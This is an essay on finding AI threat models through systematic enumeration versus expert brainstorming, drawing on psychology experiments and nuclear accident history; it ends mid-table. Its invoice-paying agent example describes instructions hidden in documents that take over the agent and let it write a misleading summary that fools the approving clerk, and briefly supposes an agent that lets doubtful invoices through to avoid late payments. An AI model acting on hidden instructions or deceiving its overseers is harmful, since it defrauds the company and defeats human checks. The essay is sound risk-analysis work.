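# Systematic enumeration and expert brainstorming as ways to find AI threat models

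## What the two approaches are and how completeness is judged

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved and the result. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety write threat models for harms ranging from a stolen password to a pandemic, and use them to decide what to test and what to guard against. They find threat models in two broad ways. In expert brainstorming, people who know a subject think, talk and write down what occurs to them. In systematic enumeration, they follow a fixed procedure whose steps should cover a defined space of possibilities, so the result depends less on what happens to come to mind.

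Usage of the term "threat model" varies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat modeling" mostly for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and calls the general task of tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm "scenario building". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also applies "threat model" to loss of control over an AI system. The wider usage is more convenient because an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. A risk pathway is a single chain of events and conditions leading from a starting point to a harm, and one threat model may contain several pathways.

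If a threat is never identified, nobody tests for it or installs a safeguard against it, and the finished safety assessment looks exactly as it would if the threat did not exist. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, complain that current assessments often rest on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks deserve attention, so many pathways go unexamined. Touzet and colleagues find the published risk scenarios helpful but not yet comprehensive, because most stay inside one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that adding up the risk from only a fraction of the scenarios gives a lower bound on the total, which may be good enough for comparing two safeguards but is a poor basis for deciding whether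 a system is safe to release.

### Four methods and one fraudulent invoice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and a delivery record, checks the bank account against the company's supplier database, and releases the money. A clerk must approve any payment above $10,000. The harm to explain is that the agent pays a fraudulent invoice.

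**Morphological analysis** starts from the dimensions of a problem. The analyst lists the values that each dimension can take and then examines the combinations. For the invoice, a small version might look like this:

| Who is behind it | Where the false information enters | What is false | Why the agent accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside fraudster | An emailed invoice | The bank account | It obeys an instruction hidden in the document |
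| A dishonest employee | The suppliers' web portal | The amount | It matches the invoice to the wrong order |
| A genuine supplier that overbills | The company's supplier database | The delivery | It relies on a record that someone has altered |

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) defines a configuration as one value from each column, which together describe one possible state of the problem. The number of configurations is the product of the column lengths, here 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The analyst then keeps those that meet some criterion, most importantly internal consistency. If suppliers cannot write to the company's own database, the pair "genuine supplier" and "supplier database" is inconsistent, which removes 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 configurations and leaves 72. A fifth column with two values, for payments above and below the approval limit, would double the original 81 configurations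 to 162 before any are removed.

Most of these combinations are dull, but in one, a dishonest employee changes a bank account in the supplier database. The agent then does every check correctly and pays the wrong person. A group discussing AI risks could easily miss this case because nobody has tampered with the AI.

**A relevance tree** breaks a goal or problem down, level by level, into the parts that bear on it. The top level might be "the company pays only what it owes", and the next might be knowing who the supplier is, knowing what arrived, and controlling the release of money. Knowing who the supplier is divides again into how a new supplier enters the database, who can change a bank account, and how staff confirm such a change. The leaves are places to look, and the analyst still has to ask what could go wrong at each one. This tree includes confirming a change of bank details, which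 has no column in the grid above. However, it doesn't show whether one weakness is enough for fraud or whether several must coincide.

**A fault tree** supplies that logic. The analyst picks one unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two basic ways of joining causes. Under an AND gate, the higher event happens only if all the events below it happen. For example, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. Under an OR gate, one of the lower events is enough. The handbook adds that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the output, such as a valve stuck closed through hardware failure or closed through human error, while the inputs to an AND gate together cause the output.

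For the invoice, let F stand for the arrival of a fraudulent invoice, H for a hidden instruction that the agent obeys, R for an altered supplier record that lets the invoice pass, L for an amount below the approval limit, and C for a clerk who approves without checking. Then:

Top event = F AND (H OR R) AND (L OR C)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: {F, H, L}, {F, H, C}, {F, R, L} and {F, R, C}. Each is a minimal cut set, meaning that its events together are enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one were removed. The set {F, H, L, C} is also enough to cause the fraud, but it is not minimal, because the fraud would still go through without C.

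Now suppose the clerk decides based on a summary written by the agent. A hidden instruction that takes over the agent can then produce a reassuring summary too, so H defeats the human check as well as the automatic one. The last bracket becomes (L OR C OR H), and the minimal cut sets shrink to {F, H}, {F, R, L} and {F, R, C}. The $10,000 limit now gives no protection against hidden instructions. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to write such dependencies into the event definitions. The consequences then follow by algebra, but someone has to know how the clerk works to include the dependency in the first place.

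**An attack tree** has the same shape, with an adversary's goal at the top. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced the method to programmers with the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be installed badly, and these alternatives form an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. Schneier also assigns values to the leaves. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches.

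In the invoice case, a fraudster might spend $500 to hide an instruction in a document, $20,000 to bribe the employee who edits supplier records, or $2,100 to impersonate a real supplier ($2,000 to take over its mailbox and $100 to send a convincing notice of new bank details). If the company buys a filter that raises the cost of hiding an instruction to $5,000, the fraudster turns to the mailbox, and the cost of the cheapest attack rises by only $1,600, from $500 to $2,100. The tree would leave out an accidental double payment, because nobody is attacking.

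Security analysts now build attack trees for AI agents. In *MATRA* (2026), the root is a damaging impact, and below it are the attacker's objectives, the techniques for reaching them, and concrete routes through the system, such as an instruction hidden in a support email. The analyst takes the techniques from published catalogues of known threats and checks which ones fit the system. Schneier's own method is looser. The analyst identifies the attacker's goals, tries to think of every attack on each, gives the tree to someone else to extend, and repeats the process, possibly for months. He grants that there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Much of building an attack tree is therefore brainstorming and organising the results. A later textbook chapter, also called *Attack Trees*, explains that people can use the trees to find threats, to organise threats they already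 have from elsewhere, or both. Only finding threats bears on completeness, and a finished tree does not show whether its makers used it for that.

### Brainstorming and its disciplined forms

Expert brainstorming relies on what experts know and can imagine, alone or in groups, with no procedure that guarantees coverage. It was the normal practice at the leading AI companies when *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined their safety frameworks. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

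A brainstorm about the invoice might include a payments clerk, a security engineer and a fraud investigator. They would probably name hidden instructions, fake suppliers and bribed staff within minutes. One of them might also recall that the developers trained the agent to avoid late payments, so it lets doubtful invoices through as a deadline approaches. None of the 81 configurations in the grid contains that idea, because no column covers it. But all three might also fail to mention the altered supplier record, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the omission.

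Group discussion has a further drawback: the first suggestions set the direction, and people stop looking elsewhere. One remedy is to have everyone write a list alone before any discussion and then merge the lists. A more elaborate one is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a set of questions anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. A junior participant can contradict a senior one without either knowing it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, an early review of what AI developers could borrow from other industries, strongly recommended Delphi, but as a way to judge how likely events are, not as a way to find risks. A Delphi exercise adds threats only if the organisers leave room for experts to propose them. Its later rounds may even remove some, since an idea from a single expert can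 disappear as the group converges.

Some techniques sit between free discussion and enumeration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two from older safety industries. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a facilitator combines "what if" questions with prompts about aspects such as timing and amount. For example, applying "more" to the number of invoices per order quickly leads experts to consider a supplier that bills twice for one delivery. The guideword directs their attention, but they still have to identify the problem.

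### Recall, precision and the reference list

Recall and precision measure how well a method or team finds threats. Recall, the share of real threats that it finds, measures completeness. Precision is the share of its reported threats that are real.

Suppose the purchasing agent faces 20 real threats. A workshop reports 15 threats, of which 12 are real, so its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/15, or 80%. An analyst submits all 72 surviving configurations of a grid, and 16 of them each match a different real threat. The grid's recall is 16/20, or 80%, but its precision is only 16/72, about 22%, and someone has to read and discard the other 56 entries. If 10 of the real threats appear on both lists, the two together cover 12 + 16 − 10 = 18 of the 20, a recall of 90%. A method with modest recall can therefore still be worth using if it finds threats that the existing method misses.

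Recall is measured against the full set of real threats, 20 in this example, so calculating it requires a reference list that is independent of the method under test. No such list exists for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues observe that analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. They add that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

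Researchers fall back on substitutes for a complete list of threats, such as accidents that occurred after an analysis, an answer key that an experimenter prepared, or the pooled lists of several teams. Each has its own bias. A pooled list omits whatever every team overlooked, so it overstates every team's recall. If the purchasing agent faced five more threats that nobody had thought of, the workshop's true recall would be 12/25, or 48%, and comparing the existing lists would not reveal the difference. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and may over-represent events that drew public attention. Precision is also hard to measure, though less so, because a threat that has not yet happened may still be real.

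### Three ways to miss a threat

A threat can lie **outside the frame**, meaning the dimensions, categories or system boundary from which an enumeration starts. The agent that pays anything close to a deadline was one such threat, and working through the grid more carefully would never have revealed it. Fault tree analysts have long known about this problem. Vesely and colleagues write that the choice of external boundaries "determines the comprehensiveness of the analysis". In their telephone example, the system could be the instrument on the desk, the line to the wall, or the whole national network. They add that analysts have to narrow the boundary when money, time or staff run short.

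Other threats lie inside the frame, but **the analyst never reaches them**. Someone who reads only 50 of a grid's 72 configurations before the budget runs out misses the other 22, even if the grid is sound. Fault trees leave out some faults by design. According to the handbook, the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst finds most credible.

Finally, an analyst may **reach a threat and wrongly discard it**. In the invoice grid, the analyst removed nine configurations, reasoning that suppliers cannot write to the company's database. If the suppliers' portal copies new bank details straight into that database, some of the nine were real threats. The standard notation for fault trees makes this kind of loss hard to trace. A diamond marks an "undeveloped event", one that the analyst has not broken down further, either because it matters too little or because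 information is lacking. The diamond does not show which reason applies, so a reader cannot tell which events the analyst dismissed on a judgement that may be wrong.

More labour, or a computer to do the reading, helps only with threats that nobody got to. Finding a threat outside the frame requires a different frame, which often comes from someone with a different background. The best protection against wrongly discarding threats is to record the reason for each exclusion so that someone else can check it.

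### The dispute over structure

Mylius makes the strongest claim for systematic methods. Developers increasingly support their decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius argues that a safety case cannot provide high assurance unless it rests on a systematic method of identifying hazards. He prefers STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts examine how giving, or failing to give, each control action in a system could cause harm. His argument has force because a workshop's list contains no information about what the participants did not consider, so a reader cannot be confident that nothing important is missing. But a systematic method is still not sufficient for high assurance, because a completed enumeration shows at most that the analysts covered the frame they used.

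Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can frame the problem well enough for the most advanced AI. They argue that general-purpose systems produce new and "difficult-to-enumerate failure modes" that defy closed-world assumptions, under which everything relevant can be listed in advance. A language model connected to the internet has no equivalent of a reactor's list of pumps and valves with known ways of failing. Wisakanto and colleagues, who want a more systematic approach, agree about the difficulty. They write that fault trees of discrete component failures can fall short because an AI system can itself generate failure paths that appear on no diagram. They instead enumerate from a taxonomy of what AI systems can do, know and get access to, and they concede that no current method gives complete guarantees. Wisakanto also co-authored *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The two positions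 are not sharply opposed and differ mainly on how much a procedure can guarantee when its users don't know the full extent of the problem.

Others want structure mainly as a prompt for experts. Koessler and Schuett selected ten of the more than 100 risk assessment techniques they found. They left out fault trees because, in their view, these reduce the causes of an AI catastrophe to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains. They included the fishbone method, a looser technique in which a team chooses categories of cause and repeatedly asks "why?" within each. They judged it less likely to miss sources of risk than "mere brainstorming", but warned that a team that misses a category misses all the causes in it. They also warned that the method may only organize what people already know about problems they have thought about at length. They did not measure the advantage over brainstorming,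 which would require two groups working on the same problem, one with the categories and one without, and a reference list to check their results against.

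## Experiments on what people leave out of a list

Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind on everyday problems, such as a shortage of parking spaces or the choice of a business school. For such problems, a researcher can build a usable reference list by pooling many people's suggestions or by asking each person afterwards which items on a long list matter to them.

### What people miss when they work alone

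Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, asked students to imagine that they were on the university's parking committee. They listed every action they could think of to relieve the campus parking shortage, good or bad, with no time limit. His team pooled the actions, sorted them into a tree of broad strategies and variations, and collected ratings of how useful each would be. In his final report to the US Navy, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), Gettys reported that the typical student listed 11.2 actions. Only about 2.5 of these scored above 45, on a scale where the best action scored 100. The pooled tree contained 25 actions that scored above 45, so the typical student listed about 10% of them.

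Of the students, 63% suggested a multi-storey car park, an idea that the student newspaper was covering heavily at the time. None of the other nine actions in the top ten came from more than 10% of them. The highest-rated action, improving the trolley and local transit services, came from 7%.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. In a follow-up, Gettys's team paid one group up to $1 for each good action and another group 50 cents for each action of any kind. The first group did about as well as a group without these incentives, and the second did slightly better. But people in all three groups still produced only two or three good actions each. The programme also led to a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

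The researchers also asked participants how many good ideas they had missed, and the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. Someone who has 2.5 good ideas and believes they missed three estimates their own recall at 45%, more than four times the true figure. Gettys suspected that people made both errors because they have no sign that anything is missing when a search of memory fails to turn up an idea. Later research on HyGene, a computer model of memory, also attributes incomplete lists of hypotheses to the limits of memory, according to a National Science Foundation grant record.

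As with any pooled list, the true recall was probably even lower. Omissions may matter little to a parking committee, which may need only two good ideas. They matter more to someone looking for threats, because any threat left out could be the one that causes the damage.

The students may simply have disagreed with the ratings. Bond, Carlson and Keeney avoided this problem in *Generating Objectives* (2008) by letting each participant decide what counted. They asked MBA students from eight American universities to imagine that they had not yet picked a business school, and to list the objectives relevant to the choice. The students then ticked every objective that mattered to them on a master list of 28, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives. They had thought of 6.0 of these (44%) themselves,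 and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw them.

Some of those 7.6 may have been trivial, since ticking a box is easy. But when the students ranked their ten most important objectives, they had left an average of 4.0 of the ten off their own lists. 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. All the students had already made this decision in real life. Bond and colleagues found much the same in two further studies, including one with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, and in a project with 12 executives at a technology company.

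### Does expertise help?

Gettys's team told university curriculum advisers one or three courses that a student had taken, and asked which subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers knew how often students who took those courses majored in each subject, so they could check the answers against a list that did not depend on anyone's imagination. The advisers' lists contained the correct subject 50.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for ordinary students. A list of every subject with at least a 2% chance would have contained it 90.6% of the time. In another study, car mechanics thought of almost exactly as many possible faults as people without their training.

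Graduate students in psychology were the only group that did well. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) was originally meant to study experts, so the students worked on a problem they knew well: how to attract and keep good graduate students. They did so much better than earlier participants that the researchers gave them a second problem, on which they had no special knowledge, about a Canadian friend who has no money, cannot legally work in the United States and needs somewhere to live. On average, the graduate students found 5.0 of the six broad strategies and undergraduates found 3.2.

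Gettys attributes the difference to divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. The graduate students scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test of listing unusual uses for household objects. But test scores had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.49 with performance, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the two groups surely differed in other ways too. The result still matters for choosing who takes part in a threat workshop, because specialists aren't necessarily good at listing possibilities within their subject.

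### Talking groups and pooled lists

Gettys's team used the same task of guessing a student's major to test whether meeting as a group makes up for what one person leaves out. One person working alone produced a list with a 33.5% chance of containing the right answer. The chance was 42.7% for four people talking together and 54.0% when the researchers merged the lists of four people who had worked separately. Merging separate lists therefore added 20.5 percentage points to one person's result, and talking together added 11.3 points less than that.

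Pairs who discussed the parking problem did not do detectably better than one person alone. To test whether people would gain from seeing each other's ideas if they didn't have to talk, the team put the two members of each pair in separate rooms and sent each person's ideas to the other's screen. Both believed that the suggestions came from a computer program. These pairs listed 41% more actions than pairs who exchanged nothing, but about two thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations. Their overall score was 6.9% higher, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

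In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that groups talking together produced roughly half as many ideas as the same number of people working alone. They traced most of the loss to taking turns. In the last of their four experiments, people sat in separate rooms, and lights showed them when someone else was speaking. Those who had to wait for their turn did about as badly as a face-to-face group, while those who could speak at any time did about as well as people working alone. The two rival explanations, fear of criticism and the temptation to leave the work to others, accounted for much less of the loss.

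These results support collecting separate lists before a workshop begins, but they don't show that the discussion afterwards is useless. Everyone in these experiments knew roughly the same things, whereas a group can find some threats only when one participant knows how the software works and another knows how the staff use it.

### Prompts and categories

Gettys's team wanted to learn whether participants lacked the missing ideas or just couldn't recall them. They waited until people working on the parking problem said they had nothing to add, then gave some of them general hints, such as finding more parking without building more spaces. They gave others a specific example of the same strategy, such as painting the lines closer together.

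| | General hints | Specific examples |
|---|---|---|
| Broad strategies before the hints (of 6) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| New broad strategies afterwards | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Variations before the hints (of 40) | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| New variations afterwards | 3.4 | 1.3 |

People who had run out of ideas minutes earlier found several more once they had a general heading to think under, so they already had the knowledge. Those who saw a specific example mostly produced small variations on it. People who simply came back to the problem a week later gained less than those given a heading, adding only 0.7 to 0.9 new strategies on average, depending on the study.

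Examples can also bias people's guesses. In another of Gettys's studies, participants had to guess what a place might be from three facts: people spent only a short time there, it had unusual smells, and it was open only during business hours. Participants who first heard that it could be a bakery were more likely to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard that it could be a dump more often suggested chemical plants and sewage works. When the researchers asked for a guess that fitted the facts "for another reason", the people who produced one showed almost no bias afterwards.

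Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, reached similar conclusions about prompts. They first asked students why they had missed so many of their own objectives in choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 49% said their thinking had been too narrow and 36% said it had been too shallow. Three experiments then tested remedies for both faults. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories or when they were challenged to add more and warned that important ones were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning.

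Gettys's team had also tried a more direct remedy with the curriculum advisers. They asked many people which majors each single course brought to mind and stored the pooled answers in a computer, which displayed the majors that best fitted the whole set of courses. The advisers could then add any they had overlooked, which raised the chance that their list contained the right answer from 50.6% to 60.3%. Majors that only the advisers thought of added less than one percentage point to what the computer's list achieved. For this narrow task, a checklist compiled from other people's answers was therefore better than an expert working from memory. Even the combined lists fell far short of the possible 90.6%.

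### The car that would not start

All these remedies give people a structure to think with. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, examined what happens when that structure is incomplete (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted in a 2012 collection). Participants saw a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each main branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Some participants saw a pruned tree with three named branches and the same catch-all. The instructions told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

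*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, shown here as percentages. A dash marks a branch that the researchers removed.

| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, first pruned tree (29) | Students, second pruned tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
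| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | about 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 6.0 | 44.1 |

The last row adds the shares of the removed branches to "other", because removing a branch from the page doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason. For the first pruned tree, "other" should therefore get 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but the students gave it 14.0%.

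The rest went to the branches that were still visible, roughly in proportion to their shares on the full tree. There, the four categories that survived the first pruning had received a total of 61.1%. Scaled up to total 100%, their shares would be 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for everything else. The students' actual answers were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%, almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist.

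The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive as lay persons". That seems a little harsh. The mechanics' figure for "other" rose from 6.0% with the full tree to 21.5% with the pruned one. This was 41% of the increase needed to cover the missing causes, compared with 16% for students given the same tree, though the groups were small and the difference may be partly chance. The mechanics still fell well short. Those who saw the full tree gave 24.8% to the ignition system alone, more than those who saw the pruned tree gave to all the missing causes together.

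Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, ran the experiment with hospitality professionals, using a tree of reasons for a restaurant's poor results. The professionals also underestimated the catch-all category when branches were missing.

### Why the missing branches had so little effect

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all of them in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader who sees no mention of the ignition system doesn't think of it, and so doesn't count it under "other". The second is ambiguity. A driver who turns the key and hears nothing may not distinguish a dead battery from a broken starter, so a reader may count starter problems under "battery" if the tree has no better label.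 The third is trust in the tree's author. A reader may reasonably assume that the author included the most important causes, and that "other" covers only unusual ones.

The car experiment gives some support to each explanation. Trust deserves more weight than it may first seem to, because the instructions described the branches shown as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. Each pruned tree left out one of the two causes that readers of the full tree rated highest, but people who saw only the pruned tree could reasonably believe that its three branches were the main ones. The mechanics had more reason to doubt this, and they did allow more for what was missing.

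Ambiguity explains these results less well. The battery, fuel and engine branches of the first pruned tree all grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.64, but some should have grown much more than others if students had been moving starter and ignition faults to the nearest label. In a second study, Fischhoff and colleagues found that readers of pruned trees thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than readers of the full tree did. Moving faults from one label to another would not change this overall likelihood. Availability explains the lower estimate, since fewer causes come to mind, though trust in a short list of causes could have the same effect.

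Availability doesn't fully fit these results either. If readers judged a branch by how many examples they could think of, listing more faults under it should have raised their estimates, but the amount of detail made little difference. Slovic and colleagues conclude that people could judge how troublesome a branch would be from its name alone. However, splitting one branch into two raised the share of failures that people assigned to the same set of faults by about 30%. People seem to have been dividing 100 points among the listed branches more than searching their memories.

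### A structure helps and misleads in the same way

Together, the experiments on prompts and the experiment on pruned trees show that people fail to recall much of what they know about a category when its heading is missing. This gives some support to Koessler and Schuett's warning that a team which misses a category will miss all the causes in it. The top level of a tree therefore deserves the most scrutiny. A branch with few details does little harm if its name prompts the right thoughts, but when a branch is missing, readers overestimate how complete the tree is.

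Fischhoff and colleagues compared incomplete trees with fuller ones, but no group worked without a tree, so the study doesn't show that an incomplete tree is worse than a blank page. They also asked for estimates and never asked anyone to name the missing causes. A mechanic asked to list five things absent from the diagram would very likely have mentioned the ignition. An "other" row at the bottom of a list of threats therefore offers little protection against omissions if reviewers only estimate its size. Asking them to fill it with named threats, and telling them that important ones are missing, is closer to what worked for Bond and colleagues.

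### From car faults to open-ended threats

The percentages should not be applied to AI. Most participants were students working for minutes or hours on an assigned problem, while a team writing threat models may have months, colleagues and a large literature. More time may help less than one would hope, though. Bond and colleagues note that the time allowed in the 2008 studies ranged from a few minutes to many days, and people still missed roughly half of their objectives. People who write threat models for a living may also be unusually good at divergent thinking, in which case Gettys's graduate students are a better guide than his undergraduates.

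Two other differences make the laboratory results look too favourable. The participants already knew almost everything they missed. They recognised their own objectives when they saw them, and a general hint was enough for them to produce ideas about parking. Some AI threats depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet, so no heading can prompt a person to remember them.

The second difference is where the headings came from. Gettys's team wrote their hints after pooling and sorting hundreds of answers to the parking problem, and Fischhoff and colleagues knew which branches they had cut, so both teams had something close to a complete list. People looking for AI threats have to choose their own headings, and they have no such list to check for omissions.

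## Nuclear plants and the hazards their analysts missed

Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they tried to list every important way a reactor accident could release radioactivity. They were soon able to compare their list with real accidents.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk from commercial nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led it for the US government. His team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent about 100 reactors.

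The team combined fault trees with **event trees**, which work forwards from a starting event instead of backwards from a harm. After a cooling pipe breaks, for example, the analyst asks whether the plant still has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether other equipment removes radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, though some are impossible because the pumps can't run without power. The analyst uses fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, a break without emergency cooling should happen once in 100,000 years.

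That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If whatever breaks the pipe also disables the cooling every time, the true figure is once in 1,000 years, 100 times as often as calculated. Missing a cause therefore distorts the estimate most when that cause affects several systems at once. An event tree also leaves out every accident whose starting event nobody listed.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, such as an interruption in the water supply to the steam generators, contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a very large pipe. Safety rules had focused on the large rupture, so by using a systematic procedure the team found dangers that the experts had underrated.

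In 1978 a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The group approved of the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but held that no set of event trees and fault trees can be complete in the mathematical sense. At best, analysts can give good reasons to think whatever they left out adds little to the risk. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people mattered as little as the study concluded. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

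Lewis's standard is more realistic than completeness but still hard to meet. To show that the omissions are small, analysts need some idea of what they are, and the finished tree is little help. The car experiment showed that people make too little allowance for branches they cannot see.

### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators used pumps that normally did other jobs to keep the core covered with water.

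Peach Bottom has the same general type of reactor as Browns Ferry, so the study's trees already contained the kinds of safety system that stopped working in the fire. The trees did not show how one cable fire could disable all of those systems at once. After the fire, the team used the incident to estimate, in the final report, that the chance of such fires melting a core was about a fifth of the chance from all other causes combined. Because the team made this estimate after the fire, it is not evidence that the method would have revealed the danger beforehand.

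Analysts were still finding similar gaps decades later. John Stetkar, a member of the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, described some of them at a 2013 meeting (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). Analysts thinking only of equipment faults may leave out the possibility that a normally open valve closes by itself, though many different fires could cause this. Stetkar had also met analysts who dropped failure modes they assumed were unimportant, then found that they mattered after putting them back. His colleague Dennis Bley recommended keeping a catalogue of what analysts dismissed and why, so that anyone who later studies fires or changes the plant knows what to add back.

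The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut while cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, feared overfilling it, and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

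WASH-1400 contained most of the physical events in the accident, including the loss of the water supply, a relief valve that fails to close, and the small leak that results. Its defenders therefore say that it gave fair warning and the regulator paid too little attention. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, gave this argument some support when it concluded that, by the study's own figures, the industry should have expected an accident of this kind within the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

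However, the trees did not include the operators' decision to turn down emergency pumps that were working. The human errors in the study were mostly failures to act, such as not reopening a valve after maintenance. The pumps would have kept the core covered if the operators had not turned them down, so WASH-1400 included most of the events but not the pathway that led to the meltdown. The choice of plants also mattered, because Three Mile Island had a different manufacturer from Surry and a relief valve that opened much more readily.

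An expert had already noticed the step missing from the trees. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was at low power and came to no serious harm. After reading a report of the incident, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, realised what could happen at higher power. In early 1978 he urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had still not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

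### How STPA works

At Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood the state of the plant and gave the wrong commands to equipment that was mostly working. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind, which can happen even when no part breaks. She starts from the premise that accidents result from inadequate control, whether by a person or by software.

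One emergency system uses steam from the reactor to drive a turbine, which pumps water back into the reactor. The analysts first list the **losses** they want to prevent, such as deaths, damaged equipment or lost electricity production. They then list the **hazards**, which are states of the system, such as a turbine running beyond its limits, that can lead to those losses. There are typically five to ten hazards, according to the NRC transcript, and listing them is a tabletop exercise.

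Next, the analysts draw the **control structure**, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. In this system, an operator sets the water flow that the pump should deliver, and a digital controller opens or closes a governor valve, which regulates the steam. The digital controller receives the turbine speed, but the operator sees only the water flow. Each controller, human or digital, has a process model, which is its picture of the plant's state. A person's process model comes from training and experience, and a computer's is part of its software.

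The analysts then take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be an **unsafe control action**. There are four types, shown here for the command to open the governor valve further:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Failing to give the command | The reactor needs water and the turbine is too slow, but the controller leaves the valve as it is |
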